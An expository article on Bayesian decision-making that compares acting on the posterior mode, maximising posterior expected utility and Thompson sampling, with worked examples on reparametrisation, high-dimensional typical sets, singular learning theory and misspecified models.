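# Acting on the most probable parameters or on samples from the posterior when the model is wrong

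## Three ways to turn a posterior into a decision

Bayesian inference is a branch of statistics in which a learner describes uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as data come in. The learner starts with a model, which is a family of possible descriptions of how the data arise, each labeled by a parameter value θ. For a coin, θ might be the chance of heads; for a neural network, it is the full list of weights. At the end, the learner has a probability for every value of θ but usually has to choose a single action, such as prescribing one treatment or building one design. The learner can act on the most probable value, average over all the values, or draw one at random and act as though it were true. These rules can lead to different actions, and the case for each changes when none of the descriptions in the model is true.

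### Prior, likelihood, posterior and utility

The prior is a probability distribution over θ that records how plausible each value seemed before the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data y if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / Σ p(θ′) p(y | θ′)

The sum runs over all parameter values θ′ and becomes an integral when θ is continuous. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the data. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), the formula assumes that the prior exactly encodes the user's beliefs and that the likelihood exactly matches how the data arose, or at least how the user thinks they arose. Real analyses almost never satisfy either assumption.

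A choice also needs a utility, u(a, θ), which measures how good the result is if the learner takes action a and θ is true. Statisticians more often use a loss, which is utility with the sign flipped, so minimising average loss is the same as maximising average utility. The action can be almost anything. In Rougier's (2017) lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory*, it may be a guess at θ, a range of values for θ, or a verdict on a hypothesis, so estimation and testing become decision problems with different lists of actions.

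### The three rules

A plug-in decision is the action that would be best if one chosen parameter value were true. Here that value is the posterior mode, also called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, where the posterior density is highest. Other authors plug in other values. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, and mentions "certainty-equivalent rule" as another name for plugging in an estimate. An advantage of the mode is that it takes little computation, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every θ and a learner can search for the peak without computing that denominator.

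The expected-utility decision is the action a with the highest utility averaged over the posterior, Σ p(θ | y) u(a, θ). Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows that a learner can reach the same action by first averaging the model's predictions over the posterior and then choosing the best action under that averaged prediction. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace the rule to the axioms of rational choice that Leonard Savage published in 1954, and point out that it assumes the model is specified with perfect precision.

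Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, means drawing one parameter value at random from the posterior and taking the action that is best for that value. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the learner takes each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one.

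A small example separates the rules. There are three parameter values and two actions.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Action A pays | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B pays | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The first value is the mode, and A is best for it, so the plug-in decision is A. A learner who treated the mode as certain would expect A to pay 10, but A pays 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 on average. B pays 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, so B is the expected-utility decision. The second and third values are each less probable than the first, but B is best for both, which the plug-in decision misses because it uses only the mode.

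A learner who acts on one draw takes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 4.48. A learner who knew the true value would average 8.8. The first learner does worse because it chooses the best action for the drawn value, which is independent of the true value. Both are the first value 16% of the time, for a payoff of 10, and both are among the other two 36% of the time, for a payoff of 8. The payoff is otherwise zero, so the average is again 0.16 × 10 + 0.36 × 8 = 4.48.

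Adding a third action, C, which yields 6 whatever the truth is, widens the gap. C has the highest expected utility by a clear margin, but a learner who plugs in the mode still takes A, and a learner who acts on one draw still takes A or B. Neither rule can choose a compromise like C, because C is not the best action for any single parameter value.

### Many draws are still optimisation

The word "sampling" causes some confusion here, because statisticians also sample from the posterior to find the expected-utility decision. The average over θ is often impossible to calculate exactly. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026) uses the usual approximation, which is to draw many parameter values, average the utility of each action over all of them, and take the action with the highest average. The draws only approximate an integral, so randomness affects the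 choice less as the number of draws grows. A learner choosing between A and B would still take A about 18% of the time with 100 draws, but only about 0.2% of the time with 1,000.

The learner generally does better with more draws, but the improvement is not steady. It does worse with two draws than with one, because a sample containing the first value once and another value once favours A (10 against 8). With two draws, the learner takes A 64% of the time and averages 4.29. Only a rule that acts on one draw, or a handful, leaves the choice to chance.

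### Why a random choice cannot beat the best fixed one

Write U(a) for the posterior average utility of action a, and U* for the highest of these averages. Any random rule amounts to a list of probabilities δ(a), one for each action, that sum to one. If the random device has no connection with θ, the expected utility of the rule is

Σ δ(a) U(a) ≤ Σ δ(a) U* = U*

since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The two sides are equal only when every action with a positive probability attains U*, so randomising can break ties and do nothing more. The cost of randomising is the average shortfall, Σ δ(a) [U* − U(a)]. For one posterior draw in the A/B example it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, the difference between 4.8 and 4.48.

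The result is old and has several forms. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, extends it to any way of valuing random actions under which a mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, derive it from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which preferences between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. They use it to distinguish a posterior that expresses beliefs, which can be as spread out as the evidence warrants, from one that serves as a recipe for random action. Someone who obeys the axioms has no reason to prefer a spread-out recipe to the best single action.

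The inequality holds for every rule, including the plug-in decision, so it does not show whether plugging in the mode is better or worse than sampling. In the example, sampling did better because the mode led to the worse action. If B yielded 6 instead of 8, the plug-in decision would correctly choose A (4.0 against 3.6), and acting on one posterior draw would average only 3.76.

The proof has four premises. Each of the serious arguments for sampling denies at least one of them.

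1. The posterior probabilities are right.
2. The learner makes one choice, not a series.
3. The choice yields no information that the learner can use later.
4. Computation, including memory, costs nothing.

If the first premise is false, a fixed action can still beat randomising. Suppose the real chance that the first column of the table applies is 0.5 and not 0.4. Then A pays 5.0 on average and B pays 4.0. Averaging over the posterior leads the learner to choose B and get 4.0, while acting on one draw yields 4.4 and acting on the mode yields 5.0. The ranking is reversed, but the fixed action A still beats the mixture. The learner just can't be sure which fixed action is best. B stays ahead as long as the real chance is below 4/9, so a small error in the posterior would have done no harm. Simeone shows that the best policy may be random when the learner trusts no single set of probabilities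 and instead maximises the worst-case payoff over many of them. The proof also doesn't cover an opponent who reacts to the learner's strategy, because θ then depends on how the learner chooses.

The second and third premises fail together whenever a learner repeatedly acts and sees the results. Even then, as Icard notes, a Bayesian with unlimited resources could compare complete plans covering every possible run of outcomes, and the best plan would need no randomness. But that plan need not choose the action with the highest immediate expected utility at every step, and finding it is usually intractable. Posterior sampling is a way to keep exploring that takes little computation.

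Icard takes a counterexample to the fourth premise from work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover around 1970. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with equal prior probability, and a guesser with only two memory states must say which. The best deterministic procedure is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and barely better than chance after 500. If the guesser also switches its guess back to 99% with a probability of about 3% after each head, it is right at least 77% of the time for any run longer than a few dozen tosses. No deterministic procedure with the same memory can match this. A guesser with enough memory to count the tails would not need the random step.

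### What it means for the model to be wrong

The first premise matters most when the model is wrong. A model is correctly specified if at least one parameter value gives the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. In a misspecified model, the statement "the first value has probability 0.4" loses its plain meaning, because neither the first value nor any other is the true one.

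Posterior probabilities can mislead because the model is wrong or because the prior is wrong. Suppose a learner treats coin tosses as independent, with a constant chance θ of heads. If the real tosses come in streaks, no θ describes them and the model is misspecified. If the tosses are independent but the coin is biased, and the learner began almost certain that it was fair, only the prior is misspecified. A long enough run of tosses will normally correct this. Jewson notes that in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, whereas more data generally cannot correct a wrong model.

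Sampling error is less serious. After five tosses the learner may have an unrepresentative result, even with a sound model and a sensible prior, but the posterior is still wide and narrows around the truth as tosses accumulate. Inaccurate computation is an error in calculating the posterior. Exact posteriors are rarely available for large models, so practitioners use substitutes such as a bell curve fitted around the peak. Watson and Holmes count several approximate methods as "misspecified by design", and their effect on a decision can be much the same as that of a wrong model. The remedy differs because a better algorithm brings the learner closer to the exact posterior but does not correct a wrong model.

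The usual measure of how wrong a distribution q is, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average difference between an observation's log-probability under the true distribution p* and its log-probability under q, taken over observations drawn from p*. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since exchanging p* and q generally changes its value. Within a wrong model, one parameter value typically has a smaller divergence from the truth than all the others. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) treats the corresponding distribution as the best one in the model. Its parameter value is called the pseudo-true parameter, and the posterior often settles around it.

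The closest available distribution can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Watson and Holmes imagine a statistician who fits a normal distribution to data from an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. The closest normal distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution, as *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) confirms. If waits average one minute, both equal one minute, and the KL divergence is about 0.42 in natural logarithms. The error does no harm if a decision depends only on the average wait. But it matters a great deal when planning for waits above five minutes, because the normal distribution puts their probability at about 0.003% when it is really about 0.7%, and more data will not correct this.

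## What the posterior mode says even when the model is right

Acting on the posterior mode can lead to a poor decision even when the model is correctly specified, the prior is sensible and the computation is exact. The mode depends only on the height of the density, whereas expected utility depends on how much probability lies in each region of parameter values, which is density multiplied by volume. Most of the probability can lie far from the mode, especially when there are many parameters.

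### The loss that leads to the mode

The simplest decision is a guess, a, at the value of θ. The best guess depends on the loss assigned to errors. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the best guess is the posterior mean, and if it is proportional to the absolute error, the best guess is the posterior median, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains. Under 0-1 loss, a correct guess has a loss of zero and every wrong guess has a loss of one. When θ has finitely many possible values, the expected loss of a guess is then 1 − p(a | y), so choosing the posterior mode, the most probable value, minimizes expected loss and therefore maximizes expected utility. *Inferences from prior-based loss functions* (2011) includes a proof.

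With a continuous parameter, any single value has probability zero, so every guess has an expected loss of one. The usual way around this is to allow a tolerance ε, so that a guess costs nothing if it falls within ε of θ and one otherwise. The expected loss is then

1 − P(|θ − a| < ε | y) ≈ 1 − 2ε · p(a | y)

which is smallest where the density is highest. As ε shrinks to zero, the best guess should therefore approach the mode.

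Bassett and Deride (2016) show in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that this argument can fail. They construct a continuous density whose single highest point is the top of a sharp spike of height 1 at zero. The density also has plateaus near 1, 2, 3 and so on. The nth plateau has height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and width about 2⁻ⁿ, so later plateaus are narrower but closer to the height of the spike. With a tolerance of 1/32, a guess of zero is right with probability about 0.052, because the spike falls away steeply on both sides. A guess in the middle of the fourth plateau is right with probability at least 0.058. Smaller tolerances favour plateaus further out, so the best guess never approaches zero.

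The last step of the usual argument fails because the approximation can become accurate for each guess taken separately without the best guesses converging. Bassett and Deride also prove that the limit does hold if, for some height, the parameter values with a density above that height form a bounded set with a non-empty interior. Every posterior whose density has a single peak and never rises again away from it meets this condition, including every log-concave posterior (one whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, like that of a normal distribution). The counterexample is contrived, and the usual argument is sound for most posteriors used in practice.

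The loss function is a bigger problem. Zero-one loss with a small tolerance penalizes all errors beyond that tolerance equally. That suits a choice between a few distinct diagnoses, but it is poorly suited to choosing a drug dose or the height of a flood wall.

Pereyra (2016), in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models*, offers a better defence. The setting is image restoration, where researchers routinely compute the mode for images with over a million pixels and get good results that 0-1 loss does not explain. Let φ(θ) be the negative log of the posterior density, and let the loss from guessing a when θ is true be

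D(a, θ) = φ(a) − φ(θ) − φ′(θ)(a − θ)

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of the curve φ at a above its tangent line at θ. For a smooth, strongly log-concave posterior, the average of φ′(θ) is zero, so after averaging over θ, only φ(a) still depends on the guess. The best guess is then exactly the mode, with no need for a shrinking tolerance. If a and θ are swapped in the loss, the best guess is the posterior mean. *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors are Proper Bayes Estimators* (Burger and Lucka, 2014) had already given a loss of this type for a narrower class of imaging problems.

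Pereyra's result makes the mode a legitimate Bayesian estimate, but under a loss D that is derived from the posterior and so changes with the data. A doctor's or an engineer's loss depends on the consequences of the decision and need not resemble D.

### The mode depends on how the parameter is written

Suppose a machine fails r times a year on average, where r is unknown, and an engineer with a flat prior on r sees one failure in one year. The posterior density is proportional to r·exp(−r), which peaks at r = 1. A colleague might instead use the logarithm of r, or the average time between failures, 1/r. The posterior assigns the same probability to every event in all three descriptions, but its mode corresponds to a different failure rate in each.

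| Parameter | Density proportional to | Mode | Failures per year at the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | r·exp(−r) | r = 1 | 1 |
| s = log r | exp(2s − exp(s)) | s = log 2 | 2 |
| t = 1/r | t⁻³·exp(−1/t) | t = 1/3 | 3 |

The modes move because a density is probability per unit of the parameter. Taking logarithms stretches some intervals and shrinks others, so the density falls where intervals stretch and rises where they shrink, which keeps the probability of each interval the same. Changing from r to log r multiplies the density by r, and changing from r to 1/r multiplies it by r².

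Suppose the engineer can buy a contract that covers all repairs for a year at the price of 1.5 repairs. The posterior average of r is 2, so the engineer should expect to pay for two repairs without the contract, and the expected-utility decision is to buy. An engineer who plugs in the mode of r would decline, but one who plugs in either of the other modes would buy. At a price of 2.5 repairs, the expected-utility decision is to decline, and only an engineer who plugs in the mode of 1/r would buy. The expected-utility decision is the same in all three versions because it averages the same costs over the same probabilities. Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, makes the general point that changing parameters changes the density but leaves every expectation the same.

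Plugging in the posterior mean does not solve the problem, because the mean also depends on how the parameters are written, as *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out. The average time between failures has a posterior mean of one year, which corresponds to one failure a year, but the posterior mean of the failure rate is two a year. The expected-utility decision does not depend on how the parameters are written, because it averages utilities and needs no representative parameter value.

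When the parameter takes separate values, such as the three in the earlier payoff table, the mode can depend on how they are grouped, but not on how they are labelled. Action B has the same payoff under the second and third values. If the learner had treated those two as one value, its probability of 0.6 would have made it the mode, and the plug-in decision would have switched from A to B.

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, note that a suitable change of parameters can make any setting of a continuous model the mode. A neural network's weights matter only through the function they compute, so it seems natural to look for the most probable function instead. Qiu and colleagues derive an objective for this by adding a correction for how strongly the function's outputs respond to changes in the weights. The result does not depend on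 how one parameterizes the network, but it does depend on which inputs the modeller uses to compare functions. For neural networks, the objective can also have trivial solutions with infinite density. Even when it has no such solutions, its peak need not be closer than the ordinary mode to the posterior average of the functions.

*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) takes a more general approach and measures density against a metric, a rule for the distance between parameter values that stays the same when the model is reparametrized. Once the metric is chosen, the mode no longer depends on the parametrization. But it depends on the metric, and the choice of metric, like the choice of parametrization, need not have any connection with the utility.

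### The peak is untypical when there are many parameters

A standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions is as well behaved as a posterior can be. It is symmetric, and its mode and mean are both at the origin. Yet nearly all draws lie about 10 units from the origin. About 90% are between 8.8 and 11.2 units away, and the chance of a draw within 5 units is less than one in ten trillion.

The density falls with distance s from the origin as exp(−s²/2), so it is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher at the mode than at a distance of 10. But in 100 dimensions the volume of a thin shell grows as s⁹⁹, and density times volume is greatest at s = √99, or about 9.95. Betancourt illustrates why volume grows so fast by dividing each axis into three equal intervals, with the middle one centred on the mode. The central interval is a third of the total in one dimension, the central square is a ninth in two, and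 the central box is one of 3¹⁰⁰ equal boxes in 100.

The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability. For a standard normal distribution in D dimensions, it is a shell with a radius of about √D. *StressDream* (2026) uses this fact in discussing the random noise that video-generating models take as input. *Bayesian inference* (Loredo and Wolpert, 2024) illustrates the typical set with 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is 4²⁰⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 800 heads. But so many sequences have around 800 heads that anyone who understands the coin would predict about 800.

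Whether this affects a decision depends on the utility. Let the 100 parameters be the errors in 100 parts of a machine, in standard units. If the payoff is a weighted sum of the errors, its posterior average is zero, the same as its value at the mode, so plugging in the mode gives the right decision. Draws near the mode are almost impossible, but that doesn't matter here because errors in opposite directions cancel. If wear on the machine depends on the sum of the squared errors, they can't cancel. That sum is zero at the mode but 100 on average, so an engineer who plugs in the mode will provide for no wear.

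Many real decisions lie between these extremes, because the utility is linear in a quantity that is a curved function of the parameters. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, study medical risk scores, where a doctor treats a patient if the predicted risk of an illness is high enough. Let H be the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well, and B the benefit of treating someone who would have fallen ill. Treatment maximises expected utility when the posterior average risk is at least H/(H + B), which is 12.5% if B is seven times H.

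Risk scores usually come from logistic regression, in which the log-odds of illness are a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. Suppose one patient's log-odds have a normal posterior with mean −2.2 and standard deviation 1. At the mode the risk is 10%, so the plug-in decision is not to treat. But moving up one standard deviation raises the risk to 23%, while moving down one lowers it only to 4%, so the average risk is about 13% and the expected-utility decision is to treat. Sadatsafavi and Riley found in simulations that with small and medium samples, switching from plug-in risks to average risks improved clinical decisions as much as a noticeably larger sample would have.

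### Comparing regions by free energy

A posterior may also have several regions that fit the data well, and the one with the highest peak need not hold the most probability. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a way to compare them. Let L be the loss (the average negative log-likelihood) at the best point of a region, and let n be the number of observations. The likelihood at that point is exp(−nL). Points whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n have negligible likelihood by comparison, so the region's probability is roughly proportional to exp(−nL) times the volume of the points whose loss is within 1/n of L.

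According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the volume within ε of the best loss shrinks as ε^λ when ε is small, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Setting ε to 1/n gives a mass of about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the mass is the free energy,

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most mass. In an ordinary model with d parameters, the points within ε of the best loss fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. The learning coefficient is thus half the effective number of parameters. If a model has two parameters but its predictions depend only on their sum, one direction is flat and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Neural networks have many such redundancies.

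For example, a broad region might have a loss 0.001 worse than a narrow region's but a λ that is 8 lower. With 10,000 observations and similar prior densities, the narrow region has the higher peak, by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the second term of the free energy is lower in the broad region by 8 × log 10,000, or about 74, while the first term is higher by only 10, so the broad region holds more than 10²⁷ times as much mass. The mode is therefore in the narrow region even though practically every posterior draw is in the broad one. The broad region holds more mass until 0.001·n equals 8·log n, at about 91,000 observations. By 100,000 observations, the narrow region already holds about 2,700 times as much mass as the broad one.

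The formula leaves out constant terms, such as the prior density in each region. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that such terms can compete with λ·log n in finite samples. In the example, a difference of one unit in the constants would move the crossover by about 1,100 observations. That shift hardly matters at 10,000 observations but could decide the outcome near 91,000.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its good solutions arrange the weights as regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, and a higher λ, 8.5. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 observations.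 In samples they drew from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. They trusted the comparison less below 400 observations, where the samples were harder to classify.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It replaces L with regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best one. With little data, most of the posterior mass lies on simple policies with high regret, and it moves to more complex policies with lower regret as data accumulate.

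These results describe the posterior, not gradient descent, which is how engineers usually train networks. Elliott and colleagues saw a similar progression when they trained an agent to find a goal on a grid, but Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent jump from pentagon to hexagon. *Math for AI safety* lists the connection between the posterior and gradient descent as an open question.

The comparison affects a decision only if the regions favour different actions. When they do, a learner who plugs in the mode acts on the narrow region, while one who averages over the posterior or draws a single sample acts almost entirely on the broad one. If the model and the prior are right, the true parameters are far more likely to be in the broad region.

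### When the mode is a sound guide

The mode works well when the posterior is concentrated and nearly symmetric and the utility changes smoothly. A short expansion shows why. Write m for the mode. For a single parameter and a smooth utility, the expected utility of action a is approximately

u(a, m) + u′(a, m) · (posterior mean − m) + ½ u″(a, m) · (average of (θ − m)²)

where the primes are derivatives with respect to θ. The plug-in decision uses only the first term. The second term vanishes if the posterior is symmetric, because the mean and the mode then coincide. The third is small if the posterior is narrow compared with the scale on which the utility curves. Either term is also harmless if it is the same for every action.

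With many parameters, the third term becomes a sum over directions. In the 100-part machine, each direction adds 1 to the expected sum of squares, for a total of 100. A posterior that looks narrow in every direction may therefore still be too wide overall.

More data usually make both corrections smaller. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, gives a formula for how far skewness moves the mean away from the mode. For one parameter, the shift is −φ‴(m) / (2φ″(m)²), where φ is again the negative log-density. After one failure in one year, the shift is 1, exactly the gap between the engineer's mode of 1 and mean of 2. After 100 failures in 100 years, it is only 0.01. The three modes are then 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 failures a year, and all lead to the correct decision on a contract priced at 1.5 repairs.

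Katsevich proves that, in general, a normal distribution centred on the mode approximates the posterior accurately only when the number of observations is much larger than the square of the number of parameters. A model with 1,000 parameters would therefore need far more than a million observations. When whole curves or surfaces of parameters fit the data equally well, as in neural networks, the posterior need not approach a single normal distribution. The posterior of a wrong model can also narrow, so a narrow posterior does not show that the model is right.

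A sudden jump in the utility can make the plug-in decision a bad one even when the posterior is narrow and symmetric. Suppose the load on a bridge has a normal posterior with a mean of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bridge collapses above 11 tonnes. The bridge is safe at the mode, so the plug-in decision is to leave it alone. But the probability of collapse is about 2.3%. If a collapse costs 100 times as much as strengthening the bridge, the expected cost of leaving it alone is about 2.3 times the cost of strengthening it.

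A poor summary of the posterior can still be good enough for the decision. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) develops a theory in which the importance of an error in the posterior depends on whether it changes the chosen action and how much loss that change causes. For the patient with a plug-in risk of 10% and an average risk of 13%, the difference reverses the decision at a treatment threshold of 12.5%, but at 30% the doctor would withhold treatment either way.

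## Where the posterior settles when no parameter value is true

Even when the model is wrong, the posterior usually narrows around the pseudo-true parameter as data accumulate. This is the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Once the posterior is narrow enough, the plug-in decision, the expected-utility decision and posterior sampling normally lead to the same action. Which of the three rules is used then matters less than whether the pseudo-true parameter is a good basis for the decision.

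### Why the data favour the closest value

Take two parameter values, θ and θ*, and n independent observations y₁, …, yₙ. Dividing Bayes' rule for θ by Bayes' rule for θ* removes the shared denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

log [p(θ | y) / p(θ* | y)] = log [p(θ) / p(θ*)] + Σ log [p(yᵢ | θ) / p(yᵢ | θ*)]

The prior term stays the same as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value, so the sum is roughly n times the expected log-ratio for one observation. Write K(θ) for the KL divergence between the truth and the distribution at θ. The expected log-ratio is K(θ*) − K(θ), because the true log-probability appears in both divergences and cancels. The posterior odds are therefore roughly

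p(θ | y) / p(θ* | y) ≈ [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(−n [K(θ) − K(θ*)])

If θ* is the pseudo-true parameter, K(θ) − K(θ*) is positive for every other θ, and the odds against each of these values grow exponentially. The argument does not require K(θ*) to be zero, which it would be if the model were right.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the model allows only 50% and 80%. The KL divergence from the true distribution is about 0.020 for 50% and 0.105 for 80%. A learner who starts with equal probabilities and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses will favour 50% by about 4,700 to 1. The learner is almost certain of 50%, although it is false, because 80% is further from the truth.

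*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave conditions under which the posterior of a wrong model ends up within a particular set of parameter values. The set can contain more than one point, in which case the posterior may never settle. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions for convergence to a single point and showed that exponential models, a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions, meet them under mild assumptions. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those whose unknown is a whole curve.

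### A normal posterior with the wrong width

A credible set is a region that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated samples in which it contains the value the learner wants to know. If a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters is right, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that, in large samples, the posterior is approximately normal and 95% credible sets have about 95% coverage.

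Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior of a wrong model also approaches a normal distribution under comparable conditions. The distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂, which approaches the pseudo-true parameter, but it generally has the wrong width.

Two quantities determine the error. With a single parameter, V is the curvature of K at θ*. The score is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ, and J is the variance of the score at θ*. The posterior variance is about 1/(nV). To find how much θ̂ really varies between samples, note that the average score is zero at θ̂ and that moving from θ* to θ̂ changes it by about −V(θ̂ − θ*). It follows that

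θ̂ − θ* ≈ (average score at θ*) / V

so the variance of θ̂ is about J/(nV²). With several parameters, this becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model J equals V, and the sandwich covariance equals the posterior variance.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes that observations are normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but the true variance is σ². Here V is 1 and J is σ². The posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, while the standard deviation of the estimate across samples is σ/√n. If σ is 2, a 95% credible set covers the mean in only about 67% of samples. If σ is 0.5, the coverage is above 99.9%. More data do not correct the coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

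Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposed replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance. Müller proved that in large samples this generally lowers the average loss, over repeated samples, of decisions about the pseudo-true parameter. *A Bayesian ‘sandwich’ for variance estimation* (2022) describes related proposals, including one that builds the likelihood around the equations defining an estimate instead of a full model of the data.

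The correction matters when the best action depends on the width of the posterior. Suppose the loss per unit is nine times as large for underestimating the mean as for overestimating it. The best guess is the 90th percentile of the posterior, 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. If σ is 2, the original posterior gives a safety margin half as large as it should be, and the average loss is about 26% higher than with the sandwich covariance. Under squared-error loss, the correction doesn't change the best guess, because both distributions have the same centre.

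### A payoff curve and a straight line

Correcting the width does not help if the pseudo-true parameter leads to a bad action. Suppose a learner can choose any setting x between 0 and 1, and the true average payoff is 2x − 1.5x², which peaks at 0.667 when x = 2/3. The learner has recorded payoffs at evenly spaced settings across the whole range, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The model describes the noise correctly but assumes that the average payoff is a straight line, a + bx.

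At any given x, the KL divergence is the squared gap between the line and the curve, divided by twice the noise variance. The pseudo-true line is therefore the one with the smallest average squared gap. When the data cover the range evenly, the closest straight line to x² is x − 1/6, so the closest line to the payoff curve is

2x − 1.5(x − 1/6) = 0.25 + 0.5x

| Setting x | True average payoff | Payoff on the fitted line |
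|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Because the slope is positive, the model's predicted payoff is highest at x = 1. The predicted payoff there is 0.75, but the true payoff is 0.50, which is 0.167 less than the true payoff at x = 2/3.

All three decision rules make this mistake. With 1,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation of the slope is about 0.055, so a slope of 0.5 is nine standard deviations above zero. The mode leads to x = 1. An average of straight lines is another straight line, so averaging over the posterior also leads to x = 1. Fewer than one in a billion billion random draws has a negative slope, so posterior sampling almost always leads to x = 1 as well.

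With only 100 observations, about 0.2% of draws have a negative slope, and those draws lead the learner to choose x = 0, where the payoff is zero. No draw leads to x = 2/3, because a straight line is highest at one end of the range unless it is flat. Widening the posterior would only make x = 0 more common. A learner could land near 2/3 by randomising over x directly instead of sampling the line's parameters.

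### Why the best fit can lead to a bad decision

The fitted line describes the curve reasonably well by ordinary standards. It accounts for 62.5% of the variation in average payoff across the settings, and its typical error is about 0.11. But KL divergence averages the errors over where the data lie, whereas the decision depends on how the best setting compares with the one the learner chooses. The line is 0.25 too high at x = 1 and 0.08 too low at x = 2/3, which is enough to reverse that comparison.

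The pseudo-true line also depends on which settings the data come from. For evenly spaced settings between l and u, its slope is 2 − 1.5(l + u). Two learners with the same model, the same payoff curve and unlimited data can therefore make different choices. A learner with data only from the lower half of the range would find a slope of 1.25 and choose x = 1. One with data only from the upper half would find a slope of −0.25 and choose x = 0, which has the lowest payoff.

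If the model included an x² term, the learner would eventually find the true curve from any range of settings, because that curve has the smallest KL divergence wherever the data lie. The range would affect only how quickly the learner found it. When the model is wrong, the pseudo-true parameter depends partly on how the data were collected.

### Fitting the parameters to the decision

One response is to choose parameters for the decisions they lead to, not for their likelihood. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three methods:

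- Estimate-then-optimise finds the maximum likelihood parameters and takes the action that would be best if they were true. With plenty of data, this is nearly the same as plugging in the posterior mode.
- Integrated estimation-optimisation chooses the parameters whose best action would have cost the least on past data.
- Sample average approximation uses no model and simply takes the action that would have cost the least on past data.

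The last two methods require the learner to know how other actions would have turned out. This is often possible in stock control, where past demand shows what any order would have led to. In the payoff-curve example, the learner sees only the payoff of the setting it tried. Even with the other payoffs, integrated estimation would not help there, since no sloping line would lead the learner to choose x = 2/3.

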